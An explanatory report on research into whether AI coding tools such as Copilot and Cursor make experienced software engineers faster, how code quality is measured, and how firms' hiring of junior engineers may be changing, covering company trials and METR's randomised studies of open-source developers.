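# AI coding tools and experienced engineers: productivity, code quality and hiring

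## What counts as productivity, quality, experience and hiring criteria

AI coding tools are programs that use large language models to write or change software code. The first to spread widely, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022 and suggested code while a programmer typed. By 2025 several tools could take on a whole programming task. Researchers have studied whether experienced software engineers get more done with these tools, whether the code they produce is good, and whether their employers change whom they hire.

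Published findings on AI coding tools look hard to reconcile. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers with Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Zheyuan Cui and colleagues) found that developers at three companies completed 26% more tasks with AI. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. On hiring, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) detected no effect on employment across 718 firms. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), however, reports that South Korea's major technology companies have largely stopped open recruitment of junior engineers.

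All five findings can be true together. Peng and colleagues timed one small exercise, Cui and colleagues counted tasks, and Becker and colleagues timed real work on software the participants already knew well. A firm can also keep its headcount steady and stop hiring juniors. So a reader has to know what each group measured and at which stage of the work.

### The path of one software change

Becker and colleagues explain the stages with a bug in pandas, a popular Python library for handling data. A correlation can never exceed 1, but pandas sometimes returned values well above 1. Someone who notices a bug like this files an *issue*, a written description of a bug to fix or a feature to build. Companies keep issues in trackers such as Jira.

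A programmer then takes up the issue. The project's code, or *codebase*, is stored in a *repository*, and she works on a separate branch so that her unfinished changes don't break anyone else's work. Every so often she saves a *commit*, a set of related changes with a short description, which she or anyone else can later reverse. When the work is ready, she opens a *pull request*, a proposal to change the codebase. The pandas pull request forced the results back into the range from −1 to 1.

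The next step is *code review*, in which someone other than the author reads and tests the change, checking its correctness, performance and fit with the project's style, and may ask for more work. The pandas reviewer asked whether other functions needed the same fix. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request into the main branch and the issue closes.

Users get a merged change only when the maintainers package a *release* (a numbered version of the software with a list of changes) or, at a company that runs its software as an online service, when engineers deploy the code. *Software output* is the finished features, fixes and releases that reach users, so it excludes code that has not reached them.

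If a change causes a fault after release, the team may *revert* (undo) it. As long as the software is in use, people who did not write the change will have to understand and alter it. The code's *maintainability* is how easily they can do so.

### What each measure catches

Researchers have put their instruments at almost every point on this path.

| Measure | Stage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
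| Time per task | Writing, and often the repairs after review | Whether the task was worth doing |
| Lines of code, commits | Writing | Longer code that does the same job |
| Pull requests | Submission or merging | The size of each one, and the reviewers' time |
| Resolved issues | Completion, in some firms deployment | The size of each issue |
| Releases | Delivery to users | Whether anybody uses the software |
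| Reverts | Repair after merging | Faults that nobody undoes, and code that is hard to change |

The choice of measure can change the size of the reported productivity gain. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Among those who took up AI agents that work alongside the programmer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The researchers attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the human effort each stage still needs, because new code is of little use until somebody has checked it and fitted it together.

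Most company studies report *throughput*, the number of pull requests, commits or tasks finished in a given period. *MetricSynth* (2025), a framework for collecting such figures, uses pull requests merged per team per week, while *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts pull requests opened per developer per month. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise all such counts without anyone getting more done. For example, a programmer may accept wordier code or split one pull request into three.

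Time per task avoids that problem if the researchers fix the tasks beforehand, but "time" can mean different things. Becker and colleagues mean hours of work, including the corrections a reviewer asks for. Managers often look at elapsed time instead, such as the days between opening a pull request and merging it. An engineer can spend fewer hours on a change that still reaches users later because it waited longer for review.

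Quality is harder to measure than speed. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes useful measures, including the change failure rate (the share of deployments that cause a failure) and the time a team needs to recover from a failure. A study by He and colleagues examined merge rates and reverts, and acknowledges the limits of both. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers become lenient or leave reviewing to software. The share of reverts can fall merely because the total number of pull requests has grown. Neither measure captures defects that nobody noticed, or code that works today but will be hard to understand next year. To assess maintainability, researchers have to examine the code itself or watch other people try to change it.

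### Completion tools and coding agents

A *code completion tool* suggests the next lines of code while a person types. Older editors already completed names, such as that of a function called "add_two_numbers" that the programmer had defined earlier. A completion tool with a language model can also suggest new code. Given the first line of that function, with its two inputs a and b, it will propose the line that returns their sum. The programmer still writes the code and accepts or rejects each suggestion.

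A *coding agent* carries out a whole programming task with occasional human direction. It searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. Some agents work in the programmer's editor or terminal while she watches. Others work unattended. Since May 2025, for example, GitHub users have been able to assign an issue to Copilot's agent and get back a draft pull request. Demirer and colleagues note that this distinction has blurred, since products such as Claude Code support both ways of working.

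Completion tools and agents help at different stages of the path above. A completion tool speeds up typing and leaves every later stage unchanged. An agent can produce the pull request itself, leaving the human to review it. Results from 2022 and 2023 therefore concern a different kind of work from results from 2026, even where the product has kept its name. Trials do not always separate the two kinds of tool. The participants in Becker and colleagues' trial mostly used Cursor, a code editor with both features, and could choose how to use it.

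### Four meanings of experience

"Experienced engineer" can refer to years of work, job level, time at the firm or familiarity with the codebase. These often go together, but a senior engineer who has worked for twenty years and joined the firm last week is unfamiliar with its code.

Studies define experience differently. He and colleagues group people by job title, from individual contributor through senior, staff and principal engineer to management. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* counts interviewees as senior if they have at least six years in the industry. In MIT Sloan's report on the company trials of Copilot, "less-experienced developers" means recent hires and people in junior positions. Becker and colleagues chose participants mainly for familiarity with their repositories. On average, participants had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, though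 most had also been programming for over a decade.

An engineer can have a great deal of experience in all four senses but very little practice with AI tools. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026), the research organisation where Becker and colleagues did their trial, found that respondents had programmed for 12 years on average and had used coding agents for seven months.

### Randomised trials and difference-in-differences

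People who adopt a new tool early tend to differ from those who do not. They may be keener, have more suitable work, or have been faster to begin with. A simple comparison of users with non-users does not separate these differences from the effect of the tool.

A *randomised trial* avoids the problem by assigning the AI tool to people or tasks at random. In the company trials, a random subset of developers had access to Copilot. Becker and colleagues instead tossed a simulated coin for each issue, so the same person did some issues with AI and others without. With enough tosses, the two groups of issues should be about equally hard. Participants listed their issues before the toss, so nobody could inflate the result by splitting up work afterwards.

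However, random assignment only covers the people and tasks that enter a trial. A *selection effect* is the bias that arises when these differ systematically from the ones left out. METR (2026) encountered one in a second trial, where 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the measured gain was probably too small.

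Often nobody randomised anything, and researchers have only records of who adopted a tool and when. They can then use *difference-in-differences*, a comparison of the change among adopters with the change over the same period among people who have not adopted. Take an invented firm:

| Pull requests per developer per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who adopted an AI tool | 20 | 30 | +50% |
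| Developers who did not | 10 | 12 | +20% |

After adopting the tool, the users produce 2.5 times as many pull requests as the others, but they were already producing twice as many. Their own output rose by 50%, from 20 pull requests to 30, but the others' output rose too, by 20%, perhaps because of a busy season. If the users would also have grown by 20% without the tool, they would have reached 24 pull requests. They reached 30, so the estimated effect of the tool is a 25% increase.

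This estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, that without the tool the adopters would have grown at the same rate as the other group. If they were headed for 40% growth anyway, they would have reached 28 without the tool, and its effect shrinks to about 7%. Researchers look for violations by checking whether the two groups grew at the same rate in the months before adoption. That check cannot detect an engineer who starts working longer hours in the same month she gets the tool.

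The method can also underestimate the effect of AI. If the firm had switched on an AI reviewer for everyone in the same month, and this had produced the 20% growth among non-adopters, the calculation would subtract a real effect of AI along with any seasonal change. He et al. acknowledge this limit in their estimates.

Chen and Stratton apply the same logic to whole firms that adopted at different times. They argue that the timing is nearly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth.

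### Putting results on one scale

Some researchers report time saved and others report tasks finished. We can compare these measures using the speed ratio, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| Reported result | Time with AI, if 1 hour without | Speed ratio | The same result the other way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time per task | 0.442 hours | 2.26 | 126% more tasks per hour |
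| 26% more tasks in the same hours | 0.794 hours | 1.26 | about 21% less time per task |
| 19% more time per task | 1.19 hours | 0.84 | about 16% fewer tasks per hour |

"Faster" can refer to a reduction in time or an increase in speed. Peng and colleagues' "55.8% faster" means 55.8% less time, which makes the speed ratio 2.26, not 1.56. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that using "speedup" for a change in time is a slight abuse of language.

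The conversion is exact for a single ratio but only approximate for averages over people. If AI halves one developer's time and leaves another's unchanged, their average time falls by 25%, which converts to a ratio of 1.33, but the average of their two ratios is 1.5. The second row of the table is also valid only if hours and task size stayed the same, which the researchers may not have been able to check.

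Even an accurately measured speedup does not by itself show how much more value an engineer produces for her employer, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer works eight hours, and a document and a pull request each take her one hour, so she produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. She still spends four hours on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would take her six hours with AI, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

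The gap widens as the tool improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. Much of the 200% comes from work the engineer would not have done when a pull request took five hours. METR's survey fits this pattern. Respondents reported a median speed ratio of 3 and a median gain in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR is wary of these self-reported estimates. Its own staff, who knew how far participants in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

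### Three claims about hiring

An employer who says "AI has not changed our hiring" may mean that the firm hires as many engineers as before. Chen and Stratton's evidence is most relevant to this claim, but they count people employed, which is a rough guide to hiring. A firm that loses fewer engineers than usual can hire fewer and stay the same size.

Or the employer may mean that the firm hires the same kind of person. A company that takes on forty engineers a year, half of them new graduates, could replace the graduates with twenty people who have ten years of experience. It would still hire forty engineers, but half of them would be a different kind of person. The move from open recruitment to experienced hires that *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* reports from South Korea is this sort of change, whether or not total hiring also changed.

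Finally, the test that applicants must pass could change. The same company could still hire forty engineers with the same backgrounds but stop asking applicants to write code unaided. It could let them use a coding agent in the interview exercise, or ask them to find the faults in a pull request that an agent wrote.

*Hiring criteria* are what an employer requires of the people it hires, not how many it hires. The test given to candidates is clearly one of them. The kind of person hired is a less reliable sign, since it can change while the criteria stay the same, for instance when layoffs elsewhere lead many senior engineers to apply for the same posts. Job advertisements are better evidence because employers write their requirements in them, but they don't show who got the job or what the interviewer asked.

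## Company trials of code completion tools, 2022 to 2024

Much of what employers expected from AI coding tools came from a few experiments with completion tools. The most quoted result is from Peng and colleagues, who measured a 55.8% cut in time in a trial that ended in June 2022, just before GitHub made Copilot generally available. A year later, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) built on this result to argue that Copilot's benefit was large and growing. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls 55.8% the canonical figure, which most of the literature on AI and programming productivity now cites. These experiments measured the benefit of help with typing code, before agents overtook completion tools.

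### One JavaScript server, written from scratch

Peng and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing website Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server only had to take in the text of a request and return the text of the right response, such as a file's contents or an error code, without handling real network traffic. The researchers randomly chose 45 of the programmers to get access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search.

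All participants started from the same skeleton code and could see the twelve automatic tests that the server had to pass. Each participant was timed until their server first passed all twelve. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped a lot on this task, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

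Peng and colleagues also reported that programmers with fewer years of professional coding gained more. They estimated that each additional year reduced the time saved by about eight minutes. The p-value was 0.063, which means that if experience made no difference, chance would still produce a pattern this strong about 6% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. In the same calculation, programmers aged 25 to 44 gained more than younger ones, which is odd because age and experience usually rise together. With 70 people, both results are weak evidence, and Peng and colleagues said that further studies would have to confirm the finding about experience.

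Writing a small server from scratch left out most of an engineer's job, because participants did not have to understand existing code, work out what a customer wanted or get a change through review. It is also a familiar exercise, and completion tools tend to do best on tasks that are common in their training data. Peng and colleagues chose a standard task because it allowed precise timing, and they warned that the gain might differ elsewhere.

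A six-week trial at ANZ Bank also tested Copilot only on short tasks. Its roughly 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python, and *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that the Copilot group finished 42.36% faster.

### Three trials on ordinary work

Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft (which owns GitHub), the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer each ran a trial of Copilot and gave the researchers the data. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose who could use Copilot during the trial. The manufacturer invited all its developers within about six weeks, team by team in random order.

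| Firm | Trial | Developers analysed | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to Dec 2023 | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% |
| All three | | 4,867 | +26.08% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% |

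The percentages estimate the effect of using Copilot, which is larger than the effect of being offered it. At Microsoft the invitation was an email that many people ignored, and only 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks. Over the first 29 weeks, the invited group opened 3.9% more pull requests than the others. Assuming the invitation made a difference only to people who then used Copilot, dividing 3.9% by the gap in adoption between the two groups, about 18 percentage points over those weeks, gives an estimated gain of 22% for users. The 27.4% in the table comes from applying the same method to a longer period, with more weight on the weeks when the adoption gap was widest.

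The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Among the three firms, only Microsoft's interval excludes zero. Pooling the results narrows the range, but it still runs from a 6% gain, which a manager might barely notice, to a 46% gain.

The large headcount also makes the pooled figure look better supported than it is. Cui and colleagues weighted each firm by the precision of its estimate, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of the result, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%, although the manufacturer had 62% of the developers. The manufacturer's teams all got access so soon that there was little time to compare those with it to those without. Pull requests are also a noisy measure for individuals. Before the trial, the average Microsoft developer completed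 0.86 a week, and in nearly two-thirds of weeks a developer completed none.

Accenture began an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, pull requests fell by an estimated 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Data on who was using the tool were incomplete. Including this trial lowers the pooled gain to 21%.

A difference-in-differences estimate, which ignores the random assignment, gives a pooled gain of only 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 26% from the experiments. The difference-in-differences estimate is lower than the experimental one at Microsoft (7.6% against 27.4%) but higher at Accenture (52.7% against 17.9%). Cui and colleagues reasonably trust the experimental figures more, because developers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, but the pooled experimental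 estimate is less precise. The companies ran the trials for their own purposes, and the researchers registered the study only afterwards, which removes one safeguard against choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

With only three firms, it is hard to tell why their results differ. Accenture's developers change their clients' live systems, so each pull request goes through several stages of checking, and before the trial each developer completed an average of only 0.13 a week. They may also use less common programming languages, on which Copilot is weaker. Accenture's managers pressed their teams to adopt the tool, so some developers may have used it to please their managers.

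Even at face value, the pooled gain is far smaller than the gain in the server experiment. Cui and colleagues find this unsurprising, because some work suits Copilot less well than an exercise started from scratch, and developers who save time on coding may spend it on other parts of their jobs.

### Tenure and job level at Microsoft

Only Microsoft supplied data on developers' tenure and job level. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years (Microsoft treats the exact figure as sensitive), and separately into junior and senior levels.

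| Microsoft developers | Had adopted Copilot by the end | Change in pull requests | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the firm | 81.6% | +39% | 0.21 |
| Longer time at the firm | 72.1% | +13% | |
| Junior level | 79.2% | +40% | 0.13 |
| Senior level | 74.4% | +7% | |

The differences in adoption are fairly reliable. The differences in gains look large but are not statistically significant, though they are in the same direction for commits and for builds (a build turns the code into a program that can run). When the developers are split into four groups by time at the firm, the estimates are a 59% gain for the newest quarter and a 5% loss for the longest-serving, but these are even less precise.

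The pattern becomes statistically significant when the researchers measure the effect of the invitation alone. Being offered Copilot raised pull requests by 15% among shorter-tenure developers and lowered them by 5% among longer-tenure developers. However, this comparison combines how many people took up the tool with how much it helped them. Longer-tenure developers were also more likely to try Copilot and then drop it, which may have lowered their measured gain. The data support the modest claim that newer and more junior people at one company were keener on Copilot and probably got more out of it.

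### Google's trial of its own tools

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with a more realistic task, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). The participants were 96 full-time Google engineers with at least a year at the company. Each engineer received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, in code they did not know, and had to turn it into a service that logged messages from a fictional product. This required searching the codebase, editing several files and updating the tests. The task ended when all the tests passed.

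Half of the engineers, chosen at random, worked with three AI features switched on: code completion, a paste function that adapts copied code to its new place, and a box for requesting a change in plain English. The other half worked with them switched off. The task took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 minutes without it, a 16% reduction. After adjusting for job level, daily coding hours and use of AI tools, the researchers' best estimate was 21% less time. The confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

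Taking 21% less time is a speed ratio of 1.27, almost exactly the 1.26 that Cui and colleagues found. The intervals are so wide that the close match is partly luck. Paradis and colleagues think their result differs from the server experiment's mainly because freelancers on Upwork vary more in skill than Google's staff.

Paradis and colleagues had predicted that engineers at higher job levels would gain more from AI, because hardly anybody at Google is a novice. The estimate was in that direction, and they suggest that senior developers "may work *even faster*" with the tools. But the p-value was 0.706, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether seniority affects the gain from AI. Engineers at higher levels did finish sooner overall, by about 15% per level. People who coded for five or more hours a day also seemed to gain more from AI, though the difference was not statistically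 significant. Peng and colleagues had found the same pattern among their freelancers.

### Why novices were supposed to gain most

The best evidence for the usual explanation came from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best and most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The researchers think the assistant passes on the habits of the best agents. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes this as information retrieval, because the right answer already exists and the difficulty is finding and applying it.

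*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) expresses the idea as a formula. A worker can solve every problem up to difficulty x, on a scale from 0 to 1. AI closes a fraction r of the remaining gap, so the worker can now reach x + r(1 − x). If r is one half, a novice at 0.2 moves up to 0.6, while an expert at 0.9 moves up only to 0.95. The expert gains little because the tool mostly offers what she already knows. The novice could not have solved the problems between 0.2 and 0.6 alone, so she cannot independently check the AI's answers to them either.

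Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, studied the Chinese technology company Ant Group, which gave an AI coding tool to 335 programmers in two departments. Programmers with the tool wrote 55% more lines of code than similar colleagues elsewhere in the firm. Those with a year or less of work experience wrote 67% more, while the increase among more experienced programmers was not statistically significant. The more experienced programmers asked the tool for help about 70% less often than the juniors, but accepted its suggestions at nearly the same rate. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that the more experienced programmers gained less because they used the tool less.

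An engineer's expertise also includes knowing her own company's system. Copilot learned from public code, so it could give a newcomer general programming knowledge but could not explain why a private codebase looks the way it does. Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI could not yet close a skill gap on complex tasks, because people still had to understand and correct its output. Later evidence has gone against the simple version of this argument. Becker and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers slowed down when they used AI, while a study announced by Corvinus University of Budapest found almost all the gains among senior developers.

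### What the trials left out about quality

Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality, though they noted that AI could raise it by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or lower it if the programmer stopped paying attention. Paradis and colleagues did not examine it either. In both trials, the work was finished once it passed the tests, and nobody had to maintain it later. Gambacorta and colleagues counted lines of code, which does not measure quality.

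*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports that Copilot users in the ANZ Bank trial produced fewer bugs and fewer "code smells" (signs of poor design). This is encouraging, but the trial used short algorithmic exercises, which give design problems little chance to develop.

Cui and colleagues could not read the companies' code, so they relied on code review records, and only from Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% after developers adopted Copilot. The number of comments, the time to merge and the number of conflicts with other people's changes did not clearly change. Like merge rates, approval rates are a weak measure when reviewers are lenient.

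The figures look worse for Accenture, where developers ran 92% more builds with Copilot and the proportion that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers may have been coding by trial and error, accepting a suggestion and then building the program to see whether it worked.

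## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

In the company trials, researchers either timed developers on set exercises or counted the pull requests they opened. Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR were the first to time experienced developers on real work in code they knew well. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and it follows programmers' productivity because faster programming could speed up AI research.

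### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The researchers recruited 16 developers, partly through their professional networks and partly by approaching active contributors to popular open-source projects. The projects had strict standards for contributions and, on average, were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average participant had worked on their project for five years, or 59% of its existence.

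Each developer listed real issues to work on, splitting up any that looked likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each issue. One issue came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, where a function that splits text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. After the toss, the developer had to work without AI and fixed the bug in 24 minutes, with nothing to correct after review.

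On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they didn't expect AI to help. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so the researchers gave developers a short training session. On the other tasks, developers could not use any generative AI, including code completion, but could still search the web. They submitted each change for review as usual, made the corrections the reviewer wanted, and reported the hours they had spent. Most also recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

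The developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without it. The issues with AI took 34% longer on average, but random assignment had put slightly harder issues in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that AI added 19% to the time, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore decent evidence of a slowdown, but it gives only a rough idea of its size. It also included only 16 developers, and the researchers estimated that some of them were faster with AI.

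### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24% on average. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For an issue that would take an hour without AI, a 20% cut would mean about 48 minutes, but developers using AI took about 71 minutes on average.

Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers' own. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI tools would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

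The developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer, but they expected AI to speed them up when it slowed them down. Their forecasts for individual issues had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Surveys about the benefits of AI ask people to make this same comparison between the work they did and the work they would have done without AI. METR knows of no other study that gathered both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. In its own survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent recalled producing about 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025, in the middle of the trial. These were different people doing different work, so the figure may be right for them, but they had no better way to check it than the 16 developers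 had. METR also examined the seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public output from only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Why AI slowed them down

The slowdown is surprising because AI use was optional. Developers who noticed that the tool was slowing them down could have stopped using it, and at worst it would then have had no effect. Their mistaken belief that AI was speeding them up explains why they kept using it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five, including this over-optimism.

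The other four causes concern the code and the tools. Developers slowed down more on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones. One who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at events such as a commit, estimated that AI had saved three hours. The projects were also large, and developers complained that the agent changed unrelated parts of the code. The AI's output was unreliable too: developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Finally, maintainers know a lot about their projects that isn't written down. One developer mentioned a line of code that had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, and the model had no access to that information.

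A simple model connects these causes. Suppose a developer needs T minutes to do a task by hand. With AI, she first spends r minutes prompting, waiting and checking, and with probability p the result is good enough to keep. Otherwise she throws it away and does the task by hand. Her expected time with AI is r + (1 − p)T, so AI saves her time on average only if r is less than pT.

Suppose a developer spends 30 minutes prompting an AI tool and checking its output, and half the time has to discard the output and do the task by hand. A newcomer to the project who would need 120 minutes by hand takes an average of 90 minutes with the tool (30 + 60), a saving of 25%. A maintainer who would need only 45 minutes by hand takes an average of 52.5 minutes (30 + 22.5), about 17% longer. These numbers are invented, and in practice developers often keep part of the output and repair the rest, but the example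 illustrates how the same tool can help one person and slow down another. Familiarity with the code shortens the time a task takes by hand. A large codebase, unreliable output and unwritten knowledge make the output less likely to be usable or increase the time spent prompting and checking.

The screen recordings fit this account. The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 84 usable hours of video, about ten seconds at a time. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. The share of time with nothing happening on the screen also rose somewhat.

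Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Developers had to use an unfamiliar editor | Those who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer |
| Developers broke the rules or hardly used AI | 3 breaches in 54 recordings; developers used AI in about 84% of the recorded tasks that allowed it |
| Developers abandoned issues selectively | Those who had left out no issues by accident slowed down by a similar amount |
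| The result came from the way of measuring time | Other measures gave similar results |
| The result came from the statistical method | Other methods gave similar results |
| The models were out of date | Most developers used leading models of the time |

The evidence was mixed or missing for the remaining ten explanations. Several developers said being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI. The issues were smaller than their usual work, and heavy users of AI may have declined to take part. Developers also chose the order of their tasks, so they could have saved the ones with AI for when they were tired, though nobody reported doing so.

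AI might also have slowed developers down because they did more on each issue with it. Becker and colleagues found that developers with AI wrote 47% more code for each hour an issue was forecast to take, but the p-value was 0.16, and longer code does not necessarily do more. Developers who said that AI had widened the scope of their tasks slowed down less than the others, whereas they should have slowed down more if this explanation were right.

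A common objection to the trial is that the developers lacked practice with Cursor. Those who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though they could not exclude a benefit from much longer practice. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, so they may have accepted being slower.

All these comparisons split the work of 16 people into smaller groups, and the researchers call their analysis of causes speculative. The data on familiarity cover only the later half of the issues. The trial also doesn't rule out large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

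### One maintainer's nineteen tasks

Domenic Denicola, the only active maintainer of jsdom, took part on weekends in March and April 2025 and described the experience on his website, domenic.me. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has more than a million lines of code. Denicola completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, in about 31 hours.

Two of Denicola's tasks with AI took far longer than he had forecast. Writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour, and finding out why some tests ran slowly took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes. Denicola warns against reading much into single cases, because he misjudged tasks without AI too. One bug fix took 6 minutes instead of 20, and an infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60.

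Most of the trouble came from fitting new code into an old project. Cursor's agent did not follow the conventions of the neighbouring test files, so he kept checking its work and rewording his prompt. With a good prompt it produced three or four acceptable tests in a row before going wrong, and then he had to start a new session. The models were also poor at implementing web specifications, although these read almost like computer code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that is not in the specification, with an invented value of 16.

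His account also suggests why AI felt faster. He made a game of getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible, which was more fun than typing out near-identical tests. "But I don't think it was faster," he wrote. Without AI, he started the recording and coded without distraction in a codebase he knew.

Denicola doubts that inexperience with the tools explains much of the slowdown, since he found agent mode easy to learn. He thinks working alongside one agent at a time was the larger mistake. To work faster, he would now write detailed descriptions of all nine issues, run an agent on each at once, and review one agent's code while the others worked. An agent that took half an hour to find a file would then hardly delay him.

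### The repeat from August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents were becoming common, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and more recent ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

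| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original | Feb to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | From Aug 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | From Aug 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. An 18% cut in time is a speed ratio of 1.22, and a 4% cut is a ratio of 1.04. Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

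The change from +19% to −18% is still large, and the two intervals overlap only between +2% and +9%, so some real improvement is likely. The two figures are not fully comparable because the second leaves out six of the original developers, who may have been the least willing to give up AI. One original developer told METR that they were torn about coming back because they liked using AI so much.

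### Why METR calls this a weak signal

METR does not consider either figure a good estimate of AI's effect on developers. Based on conversations with participants, it believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

METR's trials randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, so they depend on developers who are willing to work without it. By late 2025, a growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Recruitment became harder, and the developers who expected the most from AI tended not to take part. The pay, which was lower than in the earlier trial, probably made this worse.

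Developers who did join held back some of their tasks. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because being assigned to do them without AI would be too painful. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Withheld tasks can skew the result. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI would save her 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. If she submits only the 70 to the trial, it would measure a 5% saving, although AI would save her 18.5% across all 100.

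| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 submitted | 70 | 66.5 | 5% |
| 30 withheld | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| All 100 | 100 | 81.5 | 18.5% |
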